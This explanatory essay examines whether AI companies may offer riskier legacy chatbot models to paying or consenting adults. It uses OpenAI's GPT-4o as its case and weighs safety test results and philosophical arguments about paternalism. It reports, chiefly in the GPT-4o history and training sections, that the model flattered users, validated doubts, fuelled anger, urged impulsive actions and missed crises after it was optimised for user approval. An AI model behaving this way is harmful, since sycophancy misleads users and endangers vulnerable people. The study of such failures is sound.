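# Tiered access to riskier AI models for adults who pay or consent

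## What does tiered access to a riskier AI model mean, and where has it been tried?

An AI model is the trained program that produces a chatbot's replies. Companies replace their models often, and the new one usually becomes the default, the one users get without choosing. Under tiered access, a company also keeps an older or less restricted model that is more likely to do harm, and offers it only to people who pay, accept the risk, prove that they are adults or pass a professional check. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which the American company OpenAI offered in its chatbot ChatGPT from May 2024. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it to paying subscribers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many of its users protested. By then, other users or their families were suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on the chatbot.

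An access tier is a level of a service open only to users who meet a condition. A legacy model is an older model that stays available after a newer one has become the default. A riskier model is a version or mode that is more likely to harm its user or other people than the provider's current default. This definition is relative and doesn't measure how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, so a model can become riskier without changing if a safer one becomes the default. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). It became the riskier model when GPT-5 replaced it, because OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave fewer bad answers in mental health emergencies.

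### Harm to the user and harm to others

Three harms to the user come up often. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when the response is false or harmful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to models that optimize for human approval instead of better answers. A missed crisis is a conversation in which the user is suicidal, manic or losing touch with reality and the model responds as if nothing were wrong. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other relationships, duties or wellbeing. OpenAI now counts it as a safety risk, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

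OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% send messages suggesting heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) notes that these shares amount to hundreds of thousands of people. The estimates cover users of all ChatGPT models and don't show whether the chatbot caused either problem.

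Third-party harm is harm to someone other than the user who accepted the risk. For example, a user might use the model to break into a computer network or to make sexual images of a real person, as people did with the image tools of xAI's chatbot Grok. An adult can plausibly accept a risk on their own behalf, but they can't accept one on behalf of a stranger.

OpenAI's testing used to pay much less attention to harm to users than to harm users might do to others. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and that it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The two kinds of harm also overlap, because a model that feeds a user's anger or confirms a delusion can end up hurting someone who never used it. OpenAI's later work on detecting danger that builds up over a conversation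 covers both self-harm and harm to others.

### Four conditions, and what each can establish

Payment is the easiest condition to impose, because the billing system already exists. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that when GPT-4o returned in August 2025, it was available on the ChatGPT Plus ($20 a month), Team ($30) and Pro ($200) plans, as well as on Enterprise and Edu. Payment shows that someone wanted the service enough to pay for it, but not what the user understands. The payer may not even be the user, since institutions pay for company and university plans and a teenager can use a parent's card. A price may also have nothing to do with danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said another old model, GPT-4.5, was restricted to the $200 plan because of how much computing hardware it used.

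An acknowledgement of risk requires the user to tick a box or sign a waiver, an agreement that gives up the right to sue for certain harms. The provider then knows that someone clicked past a warning, but not whether they read it. The click also happens only once, while emotional reliance builds up over months, so a person who accepted the risk in January may be in a much worse state by June. Subscribers who used GPT-4o had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat, which is decent evidence that they wanted that model but doesn't show much about whether they knew why it was no longer the default.

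Proof of age can be an identity document or age prediction, which is software that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18. In October 2025, Altman made proof of age a condition when he announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, discusses the plan alongside the scrutiny OpenAI already faced over its chatbot's effect on users. An age check can at best show that a user is an adult, and many of the people at risk from a sycophantic model are adults.

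Professional vetting requires the most from users. In August 2026 OpenAI opened two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved cybersecurity defenders working on systems they have explicit permission to test, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*; in November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating and reproducing security flaws. Vetting can establish who users are, what their jobs are and what they mean to do. That information is useful when the concern is what users might do to others, but it is close to useless for the harms blamed on GPT-4o. No profession needs a chatbot that flatters its users, and a fully vetted security engineer can still be lonely or manic.

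A provider has to look at the conversation itself to tell how a user is doing at the moment, because none of the four conditions shows this. A safety router checks the conversation and passes sensitive messages to a different model from the one the user selected.

### GPT-4o, from default to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) says the model handled text, images and sound, and answered speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person in conversation. It was also very good at keeping people talking. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted, reported that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their preferences. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users.

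The first public trouble came on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI rolled out an update that included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, a set of signals scores the model's answers, and the model shifts towards whatever scores well. By OpenAI's account, the update's combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began the rollback on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Subscribers later fought to keep a different version from the April update, although by the Journal's account the restored model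 was still sycophantic.

In the days before GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Willison (2025) observed in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Users objected immediately, and on 8 August Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By 12 August every paying user had it back by default, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

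OpenAI later gave its fullest explanation for bringing back GPT-4o in a notice dated 29 January 2026. It wrote that a subset of Plus and Pro users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). That explanation does not mention risk, but a longer post by Altman from August 2025, reproduced by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, does. Altman wrote that most users can tell fiction from reality but a small percentage cannot, and that OpenAI would in general "treat adult users like adults".

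That autumn OpenAI began to send some sensitive conversations to another model regardless of which one the user had picked. GPT-4o's supporters were furious and filled the question queue of a company livestream on 28 October. The Journal reported that Altman promised there to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults, at least for now. But according to a transcript of the broadcast (OpenAI, 2025), he made a weaker commitment, saying that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o" but would not promise to keep it forever. Altman spoke more frankly about the harm, saying that people in fragile psychiatric situations could get worse using a model like GPT-4o. He said OpenAI had a duty to protect minors, and also adults who were in no state to choose what they really wanted.

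Three months later OpenAI changed its plans, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its main reasons were that its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, now offered better personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, as the Journal took it to be, the access tier itself kept the figure down, because most of those users were on the free plan and could not have chosen GPT-4o. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated that 0.1% still meant about 100,000 people, and the Journal put it at possibly hundreds of thousands.

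The Journal reported a further reason, which OpenAI's notice left out. According to unnamed people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and they preferred to move users to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. The report is easy to believe, given what Altman had already said in public. It is also compatible with the official reasons, since OpenAI could have dropped the model both because few people used it and because it was harming some of them.

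The retirement, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm for 13 February, applied only to ChatGPT. Software developers could still pay to use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. Some users began building their own substitutes that way, but the versions they could get were not quite the one they had lost. On 17 February, Wu notes, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's own GPT-4o, and it never issued an unchanging copy. OpenAI will shut down the remaining general-purpose versions on 14 January 2027, with three months' notice, compared with the fifteen days ChatGPT's subscribers had.

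### Three questions that need separate answers

People arguing about GPT-4o tend to conflate three questions: whether an adult may use such a model, whether a company may sell it, and whether a company must keep offering it. For example, in a question from the October livestream, someone asked for GPT-4o to stay permanently, arguing that responsible adults don't need safer models. Even if that's true, it doesn't follow that the company must keep offering GPT-4o, just as my right to drink a certain wine doesn't oblige the vineyard to keep making it.

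Whether an adult may use a riskier model depends on how free people should be to take risks with their own minds and lives. Whether a company may sell it also depends on the company's conduct, including what it knows about the danger, whom it charges, and whether it profits from dependence. Altman separated the two questions when a user asked whether adults could sign a waiver and opt out of the safety router. He replied that OpenAI would give verified adults a good deal of flexibility but would not do "the equivalent of selling heroin", even to someone who had signed. On this view, a company can be wrong to sell a riskier model even to an adult who has freely chosen to use it.

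The demand that a company keep offering the model is the strongest of the three and needs its own justification. Its supporters point out that people came to rely on OpenAI's product, and some say it saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, told the Journal that getting rid of it was "evil". A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the model can resemble losing a friend. Wu, who analysed 61,846 posts on X under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, found that people also objected to how OpenAI had made its decisions and doubted that the replacements were adequate. Posts under a campaign hashtag can't show how typical such views are among users, but they do suggest that part of the grievance is about notice and transition. A company can have a duty to give users decent warning even if it has no duty to keep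 offering the product indefinitely.

Preserving a model also requires less of a company than continuing to sell it. Companies almost never delete the models they retire, according to Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*. In October 2026 a campaigner who posts as BlueBeba asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it themselves and OpenAI would not have to serve it forever. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes the proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Publishing the weights would also remove every condition described above, because a person running the model on their own computer doesn't have to pay OpenAI, prove their age or pass through a safety router.

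## How much riskier were the models that users asked to keep?

GPT-4o was worse than at least some later models at noticing that a user was in danger. Clinicians who rated answers to distressed users for OpenAI also found more faults in GPT-4o's answers than in those from the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT was running by October 2025. But GPT-4o gave more cautious advice than at least one of its successors. These comparisons don't measure how many people GPT-4o hurt. It also matters which version of GPT-4o a test used, because OpenAI kept changing the model without changing its name.

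### How user ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each update, the company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

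The April 2025 update upset that balance by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal. OpenAI defended the ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also like being agreed with, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish an answer that helped the user from one that only pleased them. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one chat to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they caused the sycophancy. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

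OpenAI had several chances to catch this before launch. Its automated tests had good results, but they covered maths, coding and chat, not sycophancy. The trial with a small group of users measured their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. It was badly suited to finding this fault, because a model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will also get good ratings in a trial. Some expert testers had doubts, but based them only on how the model felt in conversation. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

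On the Sunday night after the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user ratings looked good.

The April episode is therefore good evidence that training on user approval can quickly make a model more flattering. It is weaker evidence about the GPT-4o that subscribers got back in August, which was a different version. User preferences had shaped that version too, so it probably had the same fault to some degree, but the April failure doesn't show how severe it was.

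### Empathy, crisis detection and advice

Many of GPT-4o's supporters complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this claim. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, each ten messages long. Eight dealt with mental health problems such as panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 17-year-old's self-harm. In the other six, the user treated the chatbot as a companion, for instance by trying to start a romance with it.

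The researchers sent the same messages to GPT-4o, to GPT-5-mini (the smallest of the GPT-5 family) and to o4-mini, a reasoning model that got into the study through a configuration error. Each model went through each conversation five times, which made 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. Another AI model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions, taking the earlier messages into account. These are the average scores, with the weight of each dimension in an overall trust score:

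| Dimension | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 |
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Overall trust | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models (p = 0.115), but crisis detection (p = 0.001) and advice safety (p < 0.001) did. The newer models were better at recognising danger but worse at avoiding advice that a professional should give. Both differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini were of medium size. In a random pair of conversations, one from each model, GPT-5-mini is 36 percentage points more likely than GPT-4o to have the higher crisis detection score. For advice safety, GPT-4o leads by the same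 margin.

The overall scores are too close to separate the models (p = 0.582), and GPT-5-mini's small lead depends on how much weight each dimension gets. Crisis detection gets the most because the researchers regard a missed emergency as the worst mistake. If all six dimensions counted equally, the lead would shrink from 0.13 points to about 0.03. Calling GPT-4o riskier on this evidence therefore assumes that missing a crisis is worse than giving advice too freely. That seems right for a suicidal user but less obviously right for someone asking about panic attacks, a topic on which GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

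The averages also obscure GPT-4o's worst results. In the conversation with the 17-year-old, its crisis score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it missed the crisis in two of its five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In the conversation with a lonely retired person who was growing dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed near 10. GPT-4o's crisis detection scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.26 compared with 1.03 for GPT-5-mini. This variation matters for vulnerable users because a model that usually detects a crisis can seem safe and still miss one completely.

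Keeman and Keeman suggest that the same unpredictability explains why people loved GPT-4o. In their account, it was occasionally strikingly attuned to users, and people remember peaks better than averages. This is a guess, and the study didn't ask any users. The data don't fit it neatly either, because o4-mini's empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's and nobody campaigned to save o4-mini. The researchers reply that few members of the public ever talked to o4-mini.

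The study's scores are open to doubt because its first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no human clinicians checked them. AI graders also have known biases, including a tendency to favor apologetic wording. In the study's favor, the researchers had expected GPT-4o to win on empathy and published the result that contradicted them. The scripted user is another weakness, because a real person reacts to what the model writes, and a sycophantic spiral develops only when both sides reinforce it.

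The finding on empathy is less certain than the finding on crises. Every model received the same instruction to be supportive and warm, which may have removed the difference that users had noticed. All three also scored close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to stand out. The result supports the claim that the models were equally empathetic when told to be warm, but it doesn't establish that users imagined the change.

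The choice of models matters even more. The study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI sold to software developers, which predates both the April 2025 failure and the version that subscribers got back. It compared that version with GPT-5-mini, which was smaller than the models a paying subscriber would have moved to. None of the 14 conversations involved mania or delusions, and none of the six scores measured sycophancy directly. So the study is decent evidence that an older GPT-4o missed crises more often than a small successor did, but it provides little evidence about flattery or delusions. Outsiders can no longer repeat the study on the GPT-4o that ChatGPT's users had, because OpenAI withdrew developers' access to that version in February 2026.

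### What OpenAI measured among its own users

OpenAI has far better data than any outside researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the weekly estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07% of users) and heightened attachment (0.15%). It also estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and 0.15% of that is 750,000 people. The groups overlap, so the three shares can't be added together.

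OpenAI warned that these numbers could change materially as its methods improved, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a detector is right about 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. In a million people, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 with the condition and wrongly flag 9,999 others. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

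OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model answers to difficult conversations. They found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer on self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. This is the most direct evidence that GPT-4o was riskier, and it covers delusions, which Keeman and Keeman did not test.

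OpenAI's comparison also has gaps. The company reported the reductions without the underlying rates, so a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 60% to 29% or from 4% to 2%. It chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, so the underlying rates would not describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They also worked with OpenAI on the project and may have wanted the new work to succeed, but it is hard to see another reason for them to favor one OpenAI model over another.

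A bigger complication is that GPT-5 changed between August and October. In OpenAI's automated test on more than 1,000 challenging mental health conversations, 92% of the October version's answers were acceptable, compared with 27% of the August version's. The score rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance and from 77% to 91% on self-harm and suicide. An AI model graded the answers, passing those that broke none of OpenAI's policies, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains. OpenAI had used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the October version, which probably inflated its score, but a jump from 27% to 92% is too large to dismiss.

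When subscribers demanded GPT-4o back in August 2025, they were rejecting a version of GPT-5 that later failed most of the hard mental health conversations in OpenAI's test. OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. But the clinicians compared GPT-4o only with the October version of GPT-5, so some of the gap they found may come from two months of extra training rather than the change of generation. GPT-4o's relative risk probably grew while it was in the paid tier, because OpenAI kept improving the default model.

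The risk to GPT-4o's users may have fallen over the same months, because OpenAI introduced its safety router that autumn. The more often the router worked, the more a test of GPT-4o alone overstates the risk of the paid tier. The comparison of models doesn't show how often it worked.

### Newer models are not always safer

A legacy model is not always riskier than the model that replaces it. Keeman and Keeman's results on advice suggest this, and OpenAI's tests from 2026 give a clearer example. In August 2026 the company replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card, the document that reports the models' safety tests. In one test, simulated users push the model towards bad answers over a long conversation about self-harm. The share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant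 to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the share of unacceptable replies tripled.

OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users. It had also trusted a live trial over a warning sign in April 2025, with bad results. This time, though, it had looked for harmful answers instead of relying on whether users were pleased, and it promised to keep investigating why the test and trial results differed. GPT-5.6 Sol also still scored higher than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 85.2% on the same test.

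Results for teenagers are mixed in a different way. On OpenAI's under-18 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor for eating disorders (80.8% against 63.5%) and slightly lower for emotional reliance (92.1% against 93.7%), though OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable broadly available model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That result applies only to Astra, because OpenAI tested two other models in the family separately and covered them in an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

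Outside testers were much more critical of OpenAI's product for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported in October that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. This is consistent with OpenAI's scores, because OpenAI tested whether one model did better than another, while Common Sense Media tested whether the product was good enough. The same distinction applies to access tiers, where a default model can be safer than the legacy model beside it and still be unsafe.

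OpenAI's cards don't provide a way to calculate how far GPT-4o falls short of the models people use now. The GPT-5.6 card includes comparisons only as far back as GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across cards because its policies, test questions and graders change.

### Why test scores do not give a rate of injury

A safety test estimates how often a model gives a bad answer in a hard conversation. The number of people a riskier model injures depends on several other things. As a rough formula:

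extra injuries per week = N × v × (p₁ − p₂) × h

Here N is the number of people using the model, and v is the share of them who have a dangerous conversation in a given week. The chance of a bad answer in such a conversation is p₁ for the riskier model and p₂ for the default. The chance that a bad answer causes an injury that a good one would have prevented is h.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people use the old model, 0.15% of them have a dangerous conversation each week, and the chance of a bad answer in such a conversation is 20% with the old model and 10% with the new one. In those 150 conversations, the old model would give 15 more bad answers a week than the new one. If one bad answer in ten leads to an injury, the old model causes about three extra injuries every two weeks. If one in a thousand does, it causes fewer than one extra injury a year. The published tests provide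 evidence about the rates of bad answers, p₁ and p₂, but only for unusually hard conversations. They don't measure h, the chance that a bad answer leads to an injury, which in this example determines whether the extra injuries are a serious public health problem or very rare.

The share v is also uncertain, because OpenAI's estimates cover all ChatGPT users, and people who pay to keep a particular model may be lonelier or more dependent than average. Studies of heavy users examine this possibility. The formula also leaves out anyone the old model helped more than the new one would have.

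Lawsuits and news reports describe real injuries, but they don't show how many similar users came to no harm, or what would have happened to the injured people with another model. A better study would compare people who used GPT-4o with similar people who used the default model, and track hospital admissions, suicide attempts and changes in social life in both groups. OpenAI created two natural experiments of this kind when it removed GPT-4o for a few days in August 2025 and permanently in February 2026. The results would still need careful interpretation, because users' distress after a removal might come from losing a beloved chatbot.

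Randomly assigning users to models would give the clearest answer. OpenAI already gives different versions to different users when it tests an update, so it could ask willing participants how they are doing months later instead of only counting their ratings. Detecting a difference in serious injuries would require very large groups. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a serious injury each year and the riskier model doubles that rate. By the standard formula, a study would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few organisations apart from the provider could recruit that many, and only the provider has records of which model each person used. A study of a few thousand people could measure milder outcomes, such as loneliness or lost sleep, because they are much more common.

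## Does an adult's choice to take a risk settle the matter?

An adult's choice to accept the risk is a strong reason to let them use a risky model, but a weaker reason for a company to sell them one, and it doesn't oblige the company to keep selling it. Philosophers developed most of the arguments about such choices with drink, drugs and cigarettes in mind, so it helps to test whether each one applies to chatbot users.

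Ruth, an invented example, is 58, works as a bookkeeper and lives alone. She is lonely but of sound mind, and she runs her life competently. She pays $20 a month for a sycophantic model and talks to it for an hour most evenings. She knows that it praises nearly everything she tells it, and she likes that. She tried the newer default model and found it cold. We can assume for now that nobody else is at risk.

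### The argument for letting Ruth choose

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he wrote. On this view, Ruth's friends may reason or plead with her, but nobody may force her. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, separates two claims in Mill's principle, that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion and that a person's own good never can. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and the argument over paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, is about the second.

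Ruth also needs a seller, and Mill's claim about her own conduct doesn't quite cover the sale. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg deals with this kind of case in *Harm to Self* (1986). Suppose a borrower badly needs money and is willing to pay 50% interest. A law against such loans punishes only the lender, but it also stops the borrower from getting the loan she wants. Feinberg relies on the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that nobody wrongs a person by doing what that person has consented to. The loan may leave the borrower worse off, but on Feinberg's view it doesn't wrong her, and the criminal law should forbid only damage that wrongs someone.

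Put together, the argument runs:

1. A competent adult may take risks that fall on themselves alone.
2. Nobody wrongs a person by exposing them to a risk they have voluntarily accepted.
3. The risks of a sycophantic model fall mainly on its user, and a competent adult can accept them voluntarily.
4. So a competent adult who accepts the risks may use the model, and a company doesn't wrong them by selling it.

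Much of the disagreement is about whether people can really accept this particular risk voluntarily. Feinberg's argument is also limited to what the criminal law may punish, and a sale can be legal and wrong nobody but still not be decent.

### From refusing insulin to buying it

Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, extends the argument to dangerous products in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). She starts with the right to refuse treatment, which doctors already accept. In a podcast interview with Flanigan, also called *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, Trevor Burrus recounts her case of Debbie, a diabetic whose doctor advises insulin. Debbie understands the risk of refusing it but doesn't want to live by a medication schedule, so she tries diet and exercise instead. Her doctor has to respect that. Flanigan then asks why a patient who understands the risks of a drug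 should not be equally free to take it against advice. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements*, she argues that the reasons for respecting a refusal are also reasons for respecting self-medication.

She concludes from this that governments should abolish prescription requirements, stop requiring companies to test drugs before selling them, and end the prohibition of recreational drugs. In her 2017 Cato Unbound essay, *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate*, she points out that the law already lets people climb cliffs without ropes and work as commercial fishermen. She also takes into account the people who suffer because they can't get a product. Metapsychology's review of *Pharmaceutical Freedom* quotes her claim that regulators "wrongfully kill patients" by withholding experimental drugs. Some of GPT-4o's supporters make a similar claim when they credit the model with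 saving their lives.

Whether the extension works depends on why Debbie may refuse insulin. If she may refuse because she knows best what matters in her own life, the same reason supports letting someone buy a drug, and letting Ruth use her model. But if she may refuse because nobody may put a needle in her body without permission, the right covers only refusals, not purchases. Both reasons seem to matter in medicine, which is why many people feel surer about Debbie's right to refuse than about a right to buy whatever one wants. Ruth's case is easier than most of Flanigan's in one respect, since a conversation can't poison her. It is harder in another, because the flattery that makes her model risky is also what she is paying for, whereas insulin's dangers are a side effect of a useful treatment.

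### Is the choice really hers?

Soft paternalism accepts most of this argument. It permits interference only when a choice is not informed, voluntary and competent, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Mill would let a passer-by seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn them. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed. Other people may stop the deal that night, but if he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed, they must not interfere. Feinberg thought this was hardly paternalism, because it protects a person's real choice instead of overruling it.

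On this view, Ruth should get her model if she understands what it does to people and still wants it. What she would have to understand is a question about informed consent. But unlike the drunk man, who sobers up, Ruth goes back to the model every evening. If she asks it whether she relies on it too much, a sycophantic model is likely to reassure her. It would be fairer to ask her after a few weeks without it, but by then she might miss it badly, which would also affect her answer.

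The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *The Ethics of Smoking* (1989) that many smokers know cigarettes kill people without really believing that they themselves are in danger, and that by the time they believe it they may be unable to stop. He thought even a well-informed decision to start deserves little respect if the product is truly addictive. He compared that decision to selling oneself into slavery, because both use a person's freedom to give that freedom away. Mill also held that such a slavery contract should not be upheld.

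In a later essay, *Permissible Paternalism* (1991), Goodin argued that officials should defer to preferences that are relevant to the decision and reasonably settled. The person should also be glad to have them, unlike a smoker who wishes the craving for cigarettes would go away. And the preferences should be the person's own, rather than something an advertiser put there.

Suppose Ruth has tried three times to cut down on using the model and failed. Goodin would then support her wish to stop over her wish to continue, and so would many people who dislike paternalism. If she is content with her use, the only difficult question is whether her preference is her own. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on what pleased users, and if Ruth's model was trained the same way, the company partly created her taste for it. But people also come to like novels and their friends through exposure to them. Outside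 influence alone can't disqualify a preference, because that would disqualify every preference.

The comparison with smoking is also factually weaker. OpenAI's estimates of heightened attachment don't suggest that most users are addicted, and nobody has shown that most people who prefer an older model wish they didn't. Goodin's argument justifies helping users who want to quit, but not assuming that Ruth is one of them.

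### Conly's case for overruling her anyway

Hard paternalism allows interference with a person's informed, voluntary and competent choice for that person's own good. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* argues against Feinberg on this question, and Sarah Conly gives the fullest defence of hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Conly draws on psychological evidence that people give too much weight to the present and expect to escape dangers that harm others. Intelligent adults make these mistakes too, and information often fails to correct them. She concludes that governments should sometimes remove the bad option, and she would ban cigarettes.

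Conly argues that people often choose bad means to goals they already have, but she doesn't want the state to choose their goals. She thinks a ban is justified only if it serves people's own long-term ends, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no gentler measure would be as efficient.

A follower of Feinberg could reply that a choice distorted by bias isn't fully voluntary, so soft paternalism can already justify interfering with it. But everyone has these biases, and if ordinary bias is enough to make a choice involuntary, hardly any choice is protected from interference. Soft paternalism would then permit nearly everything Conly wants.

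Whether Conly's argument applies to Ruth depends on what she wants from the rest of her life. Perhaps she told her sister last year that she meant to join a choir and start dating again, but every evening she stays in with the model because it is easier than going out. In that case she is failing by her own standards, and Conly has a serious argument for taking the model away. If Ruth has had enough of people and wants a quiet life with some praise in it, the argument doesn't apply. A general ban would take the model away from her in either case.

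The other conditions are harder to meet with chatbots than with cigarettes. Smoking kills up to half of the people who don't quit, so a ban could have serious drawbacks and still be worth it. Nobody has measured how often a sycophantic answer leads to an injury, so nobody can show that a ban's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Ruth could also move to another company's flattering chatbot. So Conly's argument doesn't yet support a legal ban on models like GPT-4o, though better evidence of harm could change that.

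### Why her freedom doesn't oblige OpenAI to supply

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish a liberty from a claim. Ruth has a liberty to use the model if she has no duty to avoid it. She has a claim to it only if somebody else has a duty to provide it. The arguments of Mill, Feinberg and Flanigan support only the liberty. A usury law overrides the wishes of a lender and a borrower who both want a loan at 50% interest, but a lender who doesn't want to make that loan overrides nobody's wishes. Similarly, a company can refuse to sell Ruth the model without restricting her liberty in the sense that Mill cared about.

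The refusal may still feel like a ban to Ruth, because only OpenAI could supply GPT-4o, whereas a borrower turned down by one bank can try another. That strengthens the case for decent notice, but a duty to give notice comes from the company's own conduct and is temporary. Ruth's liberty to use the model would exist even if OpenAI had never promised anything, but that liberty alone would not oblige the company to keep running the model.

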